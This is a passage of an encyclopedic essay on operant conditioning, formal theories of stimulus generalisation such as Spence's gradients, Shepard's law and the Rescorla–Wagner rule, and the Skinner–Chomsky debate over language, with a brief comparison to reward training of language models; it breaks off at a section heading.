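# Generalisation from reinforcement history: animal conditioning, complex behaviour and reward-trained machines

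## What conditioning experiments showed and what was claimed from them

Operant conditioning is a form of learning in which the consequences of an act change how often an animal or a person performs it. A hungry rat that gets food after pressing a lever will press the lever more often. Getting the food is an example of reinforcement, an event that follows an act and makes it more frequent in similar circumstances. A learner's reinforcement history is the full record of which of its acts brought reinforcement, when, and in what circumstances.

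The American psychologist Edward Thorndike carried out some of the first serious experiments on conditioning in the 1890s. B. F. Skinner (1904–90) developed a precise laboratory method for studying it from the 1930s on, and in the 1950s he argued that the same principles account for human behaviour in general, including speech. Many people disagreed, most famously the linguist Noam Chomsky in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Much of the dispute concerns behaviour that has never itself been reinforced, such as a sentence nobody has spoken before or the solution to an unfamiliar problem. The same question now arises for computer programs trained by reward.

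### From the puzzle box to the lever

Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued in 2014), traced Thorndike's work of 1898 to a controversy over Darwin. Darwin had insisted that species are continuous, which put in doubt the belief that only people think, and people published many anecdotes about animals reasoning. Thorndike put a cat in a box that it could leave only by unlatching a door. The cat did many different things, and a few of them happened to work the latch. When he put the cat back repeatedly, the successful behaviour tended to come sooner and sooner, until the cat got out about as quickly as it could. Thorndike saw no thought process in this and no need for one to explain it. He said that the opening of the door "stamped in" the behaviour that led to it, and he named this rule the law of effect.

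Skinner admired Thorndike's discovery but disliked how he had measured it. Thorndike had plotted the time each escape took, which depends on how many other things a cat might do in the box and how unusual the right movement is. Skinner compared the resulting curve to one showing how large stones rise when a jar of mixed gravel is shaken, quickly at first and then more slowly. That curve is smooth and repeatable, but it is a very indirect record of how the stones knock against each other. Skinner wanted to isolate a single act and count how often it occurred.

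In Ivan Pavlov's conditioning, the experimenter presents the reinforcer together with another stimulus, whatever the animal is doing, whereas in operant conditioning the reinforcer comes only if the animal acts. For example, a hungry dog that is often fed from the same dish will come to salivate at the empty dish. Pavlovian training is measured by how much larger and faster a response becomes, and operant training by how much more often the animal acts. Skinner held that these are the only two possible arrangements, and that an event which fits neither does not change the probability of a response. An animal that learned something without a reinforcer would count against this claim.

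### A session in the box

The usual example is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever and a light, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism*. Most of the figures in Skinner's 1957 *American Scientist* article, *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, come from pigeons pecking a small lit disk, but the procedure is much the same.

The experimenter first keeps the rat short of food, since food reinforces only a hungry animal, and then opens the food tray a few times without requiring it to do anything. The movement of the tray disturbs the rat at first, but after a while the rat eats as soon as the tray opens. By then the sound of the tray has preceded food so often that the sound alone can strengthen an act. A stimulus that has gained this power through pairing is a conditioned reinforcer. Skinner's example was a light he turned on each time he fed a pigeon. The light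 soon lost its power if the food stopped coming.

A rat might not press a lever for hours, so the experimenter first gives food for a turn towards the lever, then only for a step towards it, then only for a touch, and finally only for a press. This method, called shaping, builds a new act by reinforcing successively closer approximations to it. Skinner said a pigeon could be shaped to peck a spot on the wall in two or three minutes, whereas an experimenter who simply waited for the peck might wait days or weeks. He cautioned that the peck itself usually appears all at once, either because the bird perfected it earlier in life or because pigeons inherit it. Shaping in this case directs the peck to the spot but does not create the movement.

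A rat may press the lever with either paw or lean on it with its chin, and all of these count as presses because they move the lever. Skinner used the term "operant" for a class of acts that share an effect.

Next the experimenter reinforces presses only while the light is on, and before long the rat presses mainly in the light. The light has become a discriminative stimulus. It makes pressing more probable because pressing has been reinforced in its presence, but it does not force a press as a puff of air forces a blink. This control can be quite precise. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster got a pigeon to peck in nine different ways by projecting nine different patterns on its disk.

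Suppose the rat must also pull a cord to turn the light on. Pressing brings food when the light is on, so the light's appearance reinforces the pull, and the result is a chain of pull, light, press and food. D. S. Blough used chaining to measure the eyesight of pigeons. His bird learned to peck one key, which dimmed a faint spot of light, when it could see the spot, and another, which brightened it, when it could not. Pecks at the second key in complete darkness occasionally brought food, so the disappearance of the spot reinforced pecks at the first. The bird's behaviour looked like a report on private experience, but it resulted from reinforcing pecks at the two keys. The bird kept the light near the limit of what it could see for an hour or more at a time, and Blough's curves for sensitivity to different colours were as precise as those from the best human observers.

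Most experiments, unlike those described so far, reward only some correct responses, and the rule that determines which ones is called the schedule. On a fixed-interval schedule, a pigeon gets grain for its first peck after a set time, such as ten minutes. It slows down after each feeding, then pecks faster and faster until the next. If the interval varies at random, the bird pecks at a steady rate. A fixed-ratio schedule requires a set number of pecks, like piecework in a factory. W. H. Morse and R. J. Herrnstein gradually raised one bird's requirement to 900 pecks for each feeding. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies around an average, as it does on a slot machine.

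Finally the experimenter disconnects the food tray. Pressing declines, sometimes with apparent temper (Skinner's pigeons turned from the key, cooing and flapping their wings). This decline is called extinction, and how long it takes depends heavily on the animal's reinforcement history. The bird from the 900-peck schedule made 73,000 pecks in its first four and a half hours without food, or about four and a half a second. An animal that had food for every response stops far sooner. Two animals that respond at the same rate while food is available may therefore behave quite differently once the food ends, and an observer who did not know their histories could not predict which would persist.

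### How far the laboratory results reach

These regularities are impressive within the box. Most of Skinner's records show a single animal rather than a group average, and similar patterns appeared in pigeons, rats, chimpanzees and people. James Holland, at the Naval Research Laboratories, sat human subjects in a dark room in front of a dial whose pointer sometimes strayed from zero. They had to press one button to reset the pointer, but could see it only by pressing another, which flashed a light for a fraction of a second. When the pointer strayed every three minutes, a subject rarely flashed the light just after a reset, then flashed it more and more often, much as a pigeon pecks on a fixed-interval schedule.

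Some of this agreement comes from how experimenters design their experiments. As the American Scientist article acknowledges, they choose a stimulus, a response and a reinforcer to suit each species, which removes many species differences before the session starts. The word "reinforcer" also causes difficulty, because for Skinner the only defining property of a reinforcer is that it reinforces. He saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, so long as nobody then used the classification to explain the effect. That works where someone can run the test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that food may have no observable effect on how often even a hungry animal responds. Outside the laboratory, usually nobody has run any test, so calling a smile or a word of thanks a reinforcer is a guess.

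Skinner knew that he was going beyond his data. His 1953 book applied principles from simple laboratory cases to behaviour outside the laboratory, a plan he described as an "extrapolation from the simple to the complex". The later chapters cover government, religion, psychotherapy, economics and education, using only principles introduced in the earlier chapters. He wrote that it would be rash to assert that there is no essential difference between people and other animals, but equally rash to assert that there is one until someone had tried to treat both in the same terms.

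Skinner sounded more confident four years later in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he defined his subject as behaviour reinforced through other people. A thirsty man can walk to a fountain, but asking for a glass of water works only if a listener brings it. Skinner acknowledged that most of the relevant experiments had used other species, but wrote that the results had proved "surprisingly free of species restrictions" and that recent work had extended the methods to people "without serious modification". He also set a demanding standard, judging an account of speech by how well it lets us predict specific utterances and, eventually, produce or control them.

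Skinner did not try to meet that standard in the book. He called his extension to speech "an exercise in interpretation" rather than a quantitative extrapolation of rigorous experimental results. He made little use of particular experiments and relied on facts he thought every educated person already knew. Even an admiring foreword to the reprint concedes that he offered hardly any experimental evidence for his propositions, though it maintains that he stated them in a testable form.

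Skinner's best defence of extending laboratory findings to everyday behaviour is an analogy with a cup of coffee. Nobody could easily explain the exact cooling curve of a cup on a breakfast table, yet nobody doubts that it cools lawfully, because physicists have studied cooling under controlled conditions. He suggests that the same could be true of the man drinking the coffee. The analogy supports the idea that behaviour outside the laboratory is orderly, but it gives much less support to the idea that Skinner had found all the laws. A physicist can name the other influences on the cup, such as a draught or a cold spoon, and has laws for those too. The dispute was about whether reinforcement, deprivation and the control of behaviour by stimuli were the complete list of influences on the man.

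### Three claims and three routes

Discussions of Skinner often fail to separate claims that need different evidence. The laboratory claim is that the laws of conditioning hold for simple acts under controlled conditions. The experiments above support it well, at least for the acts and animals that experimenters chose. The sufficiency claim is that these laws alone can explain complex behaviour such as conversation or problem solving. The prediction claim is that someone who knew a learner's reinforcement history could predict what it will do in a new case, including its novel outputs, meaning acts, sentences or solutions for which it has never been reinforced.

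One can accept the laboratory claim and reject the other two. The sufficiency claim predicts nothing if its defenders only find a plausible history for each remark after the speaker has made it. Skinner's interpretations of everyday speech may have this fault, and testing the prediction claim can show whether they do.

That claim is hard to test on people because nobody has a record of their reinforcement history. Skinner admitted that we can explain the behaviour of historical figures only by plausible guesses, and this is nearly as true of any adult speaker. There is also a conceptual problem, because Skinner proposed to predict classes of responses rather than single movements. He would predict that a man will open the door, but not how he will turn the knob. Whether a new sentence confirms a prediction therefore depends on which class it belongs to, and almost any sentence will fit unless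 the theorist names the class beforehand.

Skinner's writings offer three ways a history of reinforcement could produce novel outputs. The most direct is similarity. A learner gives an old response to a new stimulus because it resembles one that was present during reinforcement, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. Norman Guttman and his colleagues at Duke University reinforced pigeons for pecking at a disk lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, then showed them other colours without giving them food. The birds pecked at these too, but less the further the colour was from the original, and a shift of only 10 nanometres lowered the rate considerably.

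Shaping can produce a new act. Skinner compared it to a sculptor working a lump of clay. The finished figure looks entirely new, but each stage differs little from the one before. Shaping works only if something reinforces the intermediate steps. In the laboratory, the experimenter does this. Anyone who uses shaping to explain behaviour elsewhere has to show that parents, workmates or the physical world actually rewarded those steps.

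Recombination requires less, because the learner joins parts it acquired separately. In 1953 Skinner argued that reinforcing one response strengthens its elements wherever they occur, making every other response that contains them more probable. Speech was his favourite example, since a small set of muscles and sounds produces an enormous number of utterances, and slips of the tongue show that the pieces can move independently. In 1957 he wrote that "new forms of behavior emerge from the recombination of old fragments". This route is the most promising for language, but it also needs the most further detail. A speaker with a few thousand words could combine them in countless ways but uses very few of these, so the theory has to predict which combinations will occur.

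### Reward in language models

Engineers can log every reward they give a machine, whereas nobody has such a record for a human speaker. The most relevant programs here are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. They write by choosing one piece after another.

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained by reward. In this first stage, it learns from a very large body of writing, mostly by people, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Nothing in this stage corresponds to the food tray, because the model produces no answers to score.

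Reward training comes afterwards. The model answers a prompt, often several times. A person, a second model or a checking program scores each answer, and the training procedure then changes the model so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that took its name and some early ideas from animal psychology. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the field's algorithms as learning only from samples, each consisting of the situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation, with no prior knowledge of how the environment works. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. One well-known family of these algorithms, temporal-difference learning, corrects each forecast of reward using the forecast that follows it.

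Reward training resembles the lever box in that a consequence changes how likely the preceding behaviour is to recur. But the starting points are very different. Skinner's rat began with a few inherited movements and whatever it had learned in its cage, while a base model can already write fluent prose before it receives any reward.

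## How learning is supposed to carry over to new cases: the formal theory

Nobody meets exactly the same situation twice, as Shepard and Kannappan observed in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1990). Past reinforcement can guide a learner only to the extent that a new situation resembles an old one. Predicting behaviour from a reinforcement history therefore requires a rule for how the effect of each reinforcement spreads to other situations. Psychologists have proposed several such rules since the 1930s. These rules yield numbers, unlike Skinner's interpretations of everyday speech, and some led to surprising predictions that proved correct.

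### The generalisation gradient

Pavlov found that a dog trained to salivate at one sound would also salivate at others, and more so the closer they were to it in pitch. According to the American psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), reliable measurements came only in the middle of the twentieth century, with the pigeon experiment that Guttman and Harry Kalish published in 1956. After training a bird to peck at light of 550 nanometres (nm), they showed it eleven wavelengths from 490 to 610 nm, several times each in random order. They could get so many readings from one bird because they had rewarded only some of its pecks in training, which made it slow to stop pecking when the food stopped.

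A plot of pecks against wavelength gives a generalisation gradient, a curve that shows how responding falls off with distance from the reinforced stimulus. Blough, in *Experimental Measurement and Computation of Similarity*, warns against reading too much into its shape. Pigeons trained at 550 nm pecked more at 560 nm than at 540, though both are 10 nm from the training light. They pecked about equally at 540 and 570 nm, but the experiment compared each colour only with 550, and the two probably do not look alike to a pigeon. The number of pecks also does not measure similarity directly. If pecking drops half as much for one colour as for another, the first is not necessarily twice as similar to the training light.

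### Subtracting the unrewarded stimulus

Guttman and Kalish's birds had learned only that responding to one colour was rewarded. Animals usually also learn that responding to another stimulus is not, and the American psychologist Kenneth Spence had already worked out what should happen in that case. Spence (1938), in *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees*, described learning to tell two stimuli apart as a cumulative process. Each reinforced approach to the positive stimulus adds to its excitatory strength, Spence's term for its tendency to evoke approach, while approaches to the negative stimulus go unreinforced. The animal has learned the problem when the difference in strength between the two stimuli outweighs all other influences on its choice, such as a preference for one of the food boxes.

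In Spence's 1937 theory, excitation spreads from the rewarded stimulus to neighbouring stimuli, and inhibition spreads in the same way from the unrewarded one. The tendency to respond to any stimulus is its excitation minus its inhibition.

Suppose that pecking brings food at 550 nm but not at 560. Let excitation be 100 at 550 nm and inhibition 60 at 560 nm, each falling away along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm. At a distance of *d* nm from its centre, a curve of height *h* then has the value *h* × exp(−*d*²/450), which gives these strengths:

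| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| 540 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 544 | 92 | 34 | 58 |
| 550 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 560 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 570 | 41 | 48 | −7 |

The bird should peck most at about 544 nm, even though only 550 nm brought food, because moving from 550 to 544 nm lowers excitation by 8 points but inhibition by 14.

In 1959 H. M. Hanson reported this displacement, now known as peak shift, in pigeons. A review abstract reprinted by the Behaviorist Book Club lists it among the successes of the theories of Spence and his ally Clark Hull, but says the data went against some of their other hypotheses. The shift appears only if the two training stimuli are close together, which also follows from the arithmetic. If the unrewarded light were at 600 nm, inhibition at 550 nm would be about 0.2, too little to move the peak.

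If there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side, their effects should cancel and leave the peak where it was. *When time matters* cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which people trained this way showed no peak shift. However, this training also leaves people no simple relation to learn, so the result does not favour Spence's explanation over a relational one. Training and testing procedures also affect the shift. In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist used a simple network model of associative learning to reproduce the effects of training without errors and of testing without reward.

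There is better evidence that the two gradients interact than that one subtracts from the other. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, multiplying the gradients fitted the ants' responses to odours better than subtracting them. In the multiplicative model, one gradient gives the probability that a stimulus excites the ant, and the other gives the probability that it inhibits the ant. If the ant responds only when excited and not inhibited, its chance of responding is the first probability times one minus the second. With the curves in the example rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this would put the peak near 542 nm instead of 544. Both models predict a shift, so only careful measurement of the whole curve can distinguish them.

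The interaction also creates a problem for researchers who infer an animal's mood from its reaction to an ambiguous stimulus. They train the animal with one stimulus that leads to a good outcome and another that leads to a bad one, then show it a stimulus in between. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* points out that generalisation gradients and peak shift may influence the response, so a reaction that looks hopeful may come from a lopsided gradient rather than the animal's mood.

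### Relations or gradients?

Spence's theory was also an answer to Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, who had argued that animals learn relations between stimuli. For example, an animal trained to take the darker of two greys will often take the darker of a new pair, even when this means passing over the grey that was rewarded in training. Psychologists call this transposition, and it looks like evidence that the animal has learned "take the darker one" rather than a response to a particular grey.

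The example above gives the same result without assuming that the bird learned a relation. If the bird is offered 550 and 540 nm side by side, it should choose 540, where net strength is 55 rather than 52, as if it had learned to take the shorter wavelength. If it is offered 540 and 530 nm, it should choose 540 again, by 55 to 33, whereas a bird that followed the relation would choose 530. Spence's account therefore predicts that transposition will reverse some way from the training pair. The National Academy of Sciences' *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024) describes deriving transposition from gradients as part of his main contribution to theory. According to the abstract reprinted by the Behaviorist Book Club, Werner Honig successfully predicted transposition from a measured gradient in 1958.

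Köhler also objected that animals sometimes solve a discrimination problem suddenly, which he took as a sign that they had reorganised what they saw. Spence replied that calling this "insight" merely restated the problem, though he admitted that association theorists had no satisfactory account of it either. His own theory suggests how gradual learning could produce a sudden solution. If a chimpanzee prefers the left-hand box, the correct stimulus can gain strength steadily over many trials without affecting the animal's choices, until that strength exceeds the preference.

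People are harder to fit into this scheme because they can state a rule. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found that people's gradients at first showed a shifted peak but became monotonic during testing, with responses continuing to rise in one direction. The early peak shift was related to people's inability to describe the difference between the training stimuli. Livesey and McLaren concluded that people first generalised from physical similarity and moved to a rule as the test gave them more information.

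Even the shifted peak may sometimes result from averaging across people. If some people respond to whatever looks most like the rewarded colour and others follow a rule such as "the greener the better", the group's average gradient can peak slightly to the green side of the rewarded colour even though no individual's gradient does. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) tested this explanation in two experiments with colours and found that people's gradients closely matched the rules they reported.

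Researchers still dispute whether other animals use even simple relations, according to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*. A steadily rising gradient would not prove that they do. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found that gradients often rise steadily when the stimuli differ in intensity, and that animals may respond considerably more to some new stimuli than to familiar ones. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained to approach a panel of a certain length responded more strongly to one twice as long.

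### Shepard's law and psychological distance

The table above gives distance in nanometres, but a step of 10 nm may be large for a pigeon in one part of the spectrum and small in another. Guttman and Kalish had trained other birds at other wavelengths, and in 1965 Shepard noticed that the overlapping gradients were all rather flat near 570 nm. He compressed that part of the scale and made smaller adjustments elsewhere, which gave all five gradients about the same shape. Blough points out that this need not have worked, because no single rescaling will fit several overlapping gradients unless one scale of similarity underlies them all.

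Shepard went on to propose a law for many kinds of stimuli and species. The probability *g* that a response learned to one stimulus will occur to another falls exponentially with the distance *D* between them:

*g* = exp(−*kD*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply generalisation falls with distance. If generalisation halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter over two units and an eighth over three.

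*D* is a distance in psychological space, an arrangement of stimuli worked out from behaviour. If a researcher records how often people or animals confuse each pair of colours, a computer program can place the colours so that the pairs confused most often lie closest together. The resulting distances can differ clearly from physical ones. *Perceptual-cognitive universals* (Shepard, 2001) gives the example of red and violet, which lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than either is to green. In psychological space the colours form a circle, with the two ends of the spectrum near each other.

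The program draws the map using only the order of the similarities and does not assume an exponential curve. The exponential shape is therefore a finding about the data, although it may sound circular in the other sense to draw the map from responses and then use it to explain them. Fitting one constant was enough to match the curve to both Guttman and Kalish's pigeons and human judgements of colour. The order alone can fix the map quite precisely. In a demonstration Blough describes, a program given distances between American cities that are distorted but in the right order still puts the cities in their proper places.

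Shepard also offered a reason why generalisation should follow this law. Suppose a bird eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. It has learned that berries of this kind are harmful, but not how much they vary. Shepard represented the kind as a "consequential region" in psychological space. The region contains the point for the first berry, but its size and exact location are unknown. The chance that a second berry is harmful is the chance that a region containing the first berry's point also contains the second's.

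On a single dimension, a region of length *s* that contains the first point also contains a point at distance *d* with probability (*s* − *d*)/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. If lengths of 10, 20 and 40 are equally likely, the average probability is 0.42 at a distance of 10, 0.17 at 20 and 0.08 at 30. The probability falls by 0.58 over the first ten units and by only 0.25 over the next ten. Shepard showed that any reasonable assumption about sizes gives a roughly exponential curve, and that the assumption expressing the least prior knowledge gives an exactly exponential one. A bird that avoids the second berry has judged the two berries likely to be of the same kind, even though it may see that they differ.

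The law has a good but imperfect record. Honeybees searching for food near a landmark followed the law for both distance and direction, according to *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*. But Ghirlanda and Enquist found that Gaussian curves describe the gradients better when stimuli differ in kind rather than in intensity. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, likewise says that gradients are typically exponential on a suitable perceptual scale and that the exceptions are often Gaussian.

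This difference in shape affects Spence's explanation of peak shift. If both curves in the earlier example were exponential and equally wide, the peak would stay at 550 nm. Below 550, both curves would shrink by the same proportion with each further nanometre, and so would the difference between them. Shepard's consequential regions do not produce the shift on their own either, because if the bird knows that 550 nm is rewarded, no other colour can be more likely to be rewarded. The shift may arise because the bird cannot be sure which colour it is looking at. A bird that sometimes mistakes 560 nm for 550 has a reason to prefer a colour a little further from 560.

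The law originally covered only generalisation from one stimulus to another. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, recast it as a problem of inference and so extended it to several examples and to stimuli that are not points in a continuous space. The learner starts with a range of possible regions and, among those that fit the examples, gives more weight to the smaller ones. If three harmful berries are all small and red, the bird should worry less about large yellow ones than it would after only one such berry.

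### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Gradients describe how far learning spreads from a stimulus but not how much the animal learns about that stimulus. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that a stimulus does not always gain strength when reinforcement follows it. He trained rats with a noise that came before a shock, then added a light so that the noise and light came before the shock together. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Other rats, which had experienced only the combination, feared the light much more, although the shock had followed the light just as often in both groups. The earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

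Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that explains this result. After each trial, the strength *V* of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *r*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

where *λ* is the greatest strength that the reinforcer can support, Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present, and *r* is a learning rate that depends on how noticeable the cue is and how effective the reinforcer is. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together led the animal to expect. When the error is zero, nothing changes.

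With *r* at 0.2 and *λ* at 100, the noise gains 20 points of strength on the first trial, 16 on the second and 12.8 on the third. After ten trials its strength is 100 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 89. When the light is then added, only about 11 points of error remain, and two equally noticeable cues divide them equally, so the light can never gain more than about 5. If both cues had started from zero, each would have ended at 50.

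The order of a learner's experiences therefore matters as well as their number. Two rats given the same pairings of light and shock can differ tenfold in how much they learned about the light, because one already expected the shock. The rule also produces inhibition. If shock keeps following the noise alone but not the noise and light together, the light's strength falls below zero until it cancels the noise's. Temporal-difference learning applies much the same correction from moment to moment instead of once per trial.

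The rule can also account for generalisation if each stimulus consists of smaller elements. Suppose a colour activates five elements that share a strength of 100, or 20 each. A neighbouring colour that activates four of them will have a strength of 80, and one that activates three will have 60. This produces a gradient, but its shape depends on how many elements the theorist decides neighbouring colours share. The approach has difficulty explaining the rats that preferred longer panels. Even if a longer panel contained every element of the shorter one, its extra elements would be untrained and add no strength, so the rats should have approached both equally.

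### When a combination means something different from its parts

The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds the strengths of separate cues, so it cannot solve some simple problems. Suppose a tone alone brings food and a light alone brings food, but the two together do not. Each cue needs a strength of 100, which gives the combination a strength of 200 when it should be zero. More training does not help. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the strengths settle around 33 for each cue and 67 for the combination, so the animal would respond twice as much to the combination, which never brings food, as to either cue alone.

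The standard remedy is a configural cue, an extra cue present only when the tone and light occur together. With values of 100 for the tone, 100 for the light and −200 for the configural cue, the rule solves the problem exactly. *SSCC TD* combines configural cues with temporal-difference learning and simulates one of Pavlov's experiments, in which food came after a circle but not after a square. The dog salivated at both shapes at first and eventually only at the circle, and the simulation reproduces this change.

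Configural cues can also bring the theories closer together. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes a network whose inputs are single features and pairs of features. Generalisation in this network approximately follows Shepard's law, although the exponential decline is not built into it.

Treating combinations of features as cues makes the number of possible cues grow very fast. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while thirty features form 435 pairs and over a billion combinations. The theorist has to choose which combinations count, because a learner that treated every one as a separate cue would have too many to learn about. If it also gave the combinations too much weight, it would hardly generalise, since almost every new situation contains some combination it has never met.

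John Pearce instead treated each whole pattern as one stimulus and let excitation and inhibition spread between patterns according to their similarity, which extends Spence's idea from colours to combinations. In *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons*, two experiments on a complex problem of this kind supported the 1994 version of his theory, but only after a change to the rule for the shape of the gradient.

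### What reinforcement does not supply

Each of these theories needs a measure of similarity or a list of features before it can predict anything. Spence's theory needs the width of the two curves and a scale to draw them on, Shepard's needs a psychological space, and Rescorla and Wagner's needs a definition of what counts as a cue. Reinforcement doesn't supply these. For example, food after a peck at a 550 nm light is equally consistent with "peck at green", "peck at anything lit" and "peck at this spot on the wall".

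Researchers can measure the similarity of colours or tones in one experiment and use it to predict the results of the next, but this is much harder for most things outside the laboratory. In *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) ask whether one should compare an apple with an orange by colour, shape, taste or country of origin. At an orchard, colour is useful because it shows ripeness, but a customs officer needs the country of origin. Someone who chooses the features after seeing the behaviour can describe almost any two situations as similar, which is close to Chomsky's complaint about Skinner's use of "stimulus generalization".

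One reply is that learners discover from experience which features matter. Wu and colleagues discuss models that gradually learn to ignore features irrelevant to reward, but they consider this feasible only for simple stimuli with a handful of features chosen in advance. Natural objects may have far too many features for any learner to rule out the irrelevant ones one by one.

Something must therefore be present before learning begins, and several theorists have suggested that it is inherited. Pavlov thought that similar stimuli excite neighbouring regions of the brain, so that activity spreads between them, and Hull also regarded generalisation as innate, according to *Attention & Categorization*. Shepard argued that natural selection had shaped psychological space, because animals whose inner scale stretched or compressed the important kinds of things would generalise too little or too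 much and do worse than their rivals. This is plausible, but it means that much of the explanation lies in the history of the species rather than the individual's reinforcement history. Experience may also shape the space, but Honig and Urcuioli, reviewing 25 years of work after Guttman and Kalish, described the literature on how early rearing affects gradients as limited.

Artificial neural networks show that a learner can acquire many of its own features. In *The New Associationism*, Daniel Rothschild (2026) notes that today's networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks and, unlike Bayesian models, do not need anyone to list the possible hypotheses beforehand. They learn by gradually correcting errors, much as Rescorla and Wagner supposed animals do, and Rothschild thinks their success partly vindicates the old associationist programme. But he adds that they depend on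 computational architectures far beyond anything the associationists had in mind. Even for these networks, the training record alone does not determine what they will do in a new case, because two networks with different architectures can generalise differently from the same record.

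## The argument over language: Skinner, Chomsky and the replies

Experiments on pigeons could not settle whether Skinner's principles explain speech, so for a long time people argued from examples. Chomsky and Skinner's defenders disagreed mainly about what "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" could mean outside the laboratory, and new sentences were the hardest case.

### How Skinner explained new sentences

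*On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) traces Skinner's book to a conversation in 1934. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told Skinner that behaviourism might suit other behaviour but could not explain language, and challenged him to account for a remark such as "No black scorpion is falling upon this table". There was no scorpion to prompt the remark, and presumably nobody had rewarded Whitehead for making it. Skinner began an outline that night and worked on the problem, with interruptions, for over twenty years.

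Skinner classified utterances by what makes them likely rather than by their grammar. A mand, his term for requests, commands and questions, is an utterance that a particular consequence has reinforced, such as "Pass the salt". It becomes more likely when the speaker lacks that consequence or faces something unpleasant. A tact is an utterance that an object or event, or some property of it, makes more likely, such as "fox" when a fox runs past. Since a speaker who uses a tact is not asking for anything, Skinner had to explain why listeners reinforce it. He suggested that tacts extend listeners' contact with the world. For example, a child whose parent has taught him to name things may later be able to call that parent to the telephone.

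Much of grammar falls under a further type, the autoclitic, which depends on the speaker's own other words. ABAI, the professional association of behaviour analysts, compares the term with "enclitic", which grammarians use for a form that attaches to the word before it, such as the "'ve" in "would've". Skinner's autoclitics included words such as "not", "all" and "if", endings such as the "-s" in "runs", and word order. If Sam has rented a leaky boat, the situation evokes the raw responses "Sam", "rent", "leak" and "boat", and autoclitics then arrange and qualify them to make a sentence.

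Stimulus generalisation can produce new utterances, as when a child who learned "red" from a ball calls a fire engine red. Skinner explained metaphor in much the same way. He said a speaker calls Juliet the sun because the two have something in common, at least in their effect on him. Skinner argued that if we can show that a shared property controls the word, we need not say the speaker invented a figure of speech to express a similarity he had perceived.

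Partly filled frames can also produce new phrases. Suppose a child has learned to say "the boy's gun" and "the boy's shoe", and has separately learned to say "hat" when she sees one. (Skinner counted "the boy's hat" among the phrases already learned, but treating it as new makes the mechanism easier to follow.) Adults reinforced both phrases when a boy had something, and only the last word changed with the object. According to Skinner, this makes "the boy's ___" available as a unit that a boy's having something tends to evoke. When the child first sees the boy with a hat, his having it evokes the frame and the hat evokes "hat", so she says "the boy's hat", although people have only reinforced its two parts separately.

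This yields a modest prediction. The same child should say "the boy's kite" as soon as she can name a kite, whereas a child who learned each phrase as a whole should not. However, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner wrote that larger and larger responses come to work as single units as a speaker develops, so a phrase that looks assembled may not be. Hearing "the boy's hat" from a child is therefore weak evidence for frames unless the observer knows that she has not heard or said it before.

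### Chomsky's dilemma

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in experiments where a rat presses a bar. He argued that the words apply to almost no human speech in those strict senses, and that they cover nearly all of it only when used so loosely that they merely replace ordinary words such as "wants", "likes" and "refers to". He accused Skinner of using the experiments to make the theory look scientific and the loose meanings to make it look broad.

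The same difficulty arises even for animals. If a stimulus is any physical event an animal could react to, nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws, because much of it seems to depend on attention and whim. If only events with a lawful effect count as stimuli, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what the animal does no longer counts as behaviour.

Chomsky tested the dilemma on mands. In the laboratory, deprivation means hours since an animal last ate or drank. By that measure, everyone at a dinner table is deprived of countless things, and we decide that the relevant one is salt only because somebody asked for salt. "Give me the book" and "Let me fix it" are harder because it is unclear what the speaker has gone without. Chomsky concluded that "X is deprived of Y" is just an odd way to say "X wants Y".

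The most detailed reply came in 1970 from Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. He went through Skinner's terms one by one and argued that they are more objective than the everyday words Chomsky said they paraphrase. His argument is plausible for requests for salt. An experimenter could serve some diners unsalted soup and count how often they ask for the salt, so the claim about deprivation has a literal, testable meaning. A similar test for "Let me fix it" is much harder to devise, and Skinner did not provide one.

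Chomsky was less fair about threats. Skinner said that people respond to a threat if similar responses have ended such threats before. Chomsky objected that nobody could then respond properly to "Your money or your life" without a history of being killed. But Skinner needed only a history of lesser threats and injuries, from which the response could generalise. The main problem with his explanation is that he had no measure of how similar a robbery is to a childhood scolding.

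### Naming the stimulus after the response

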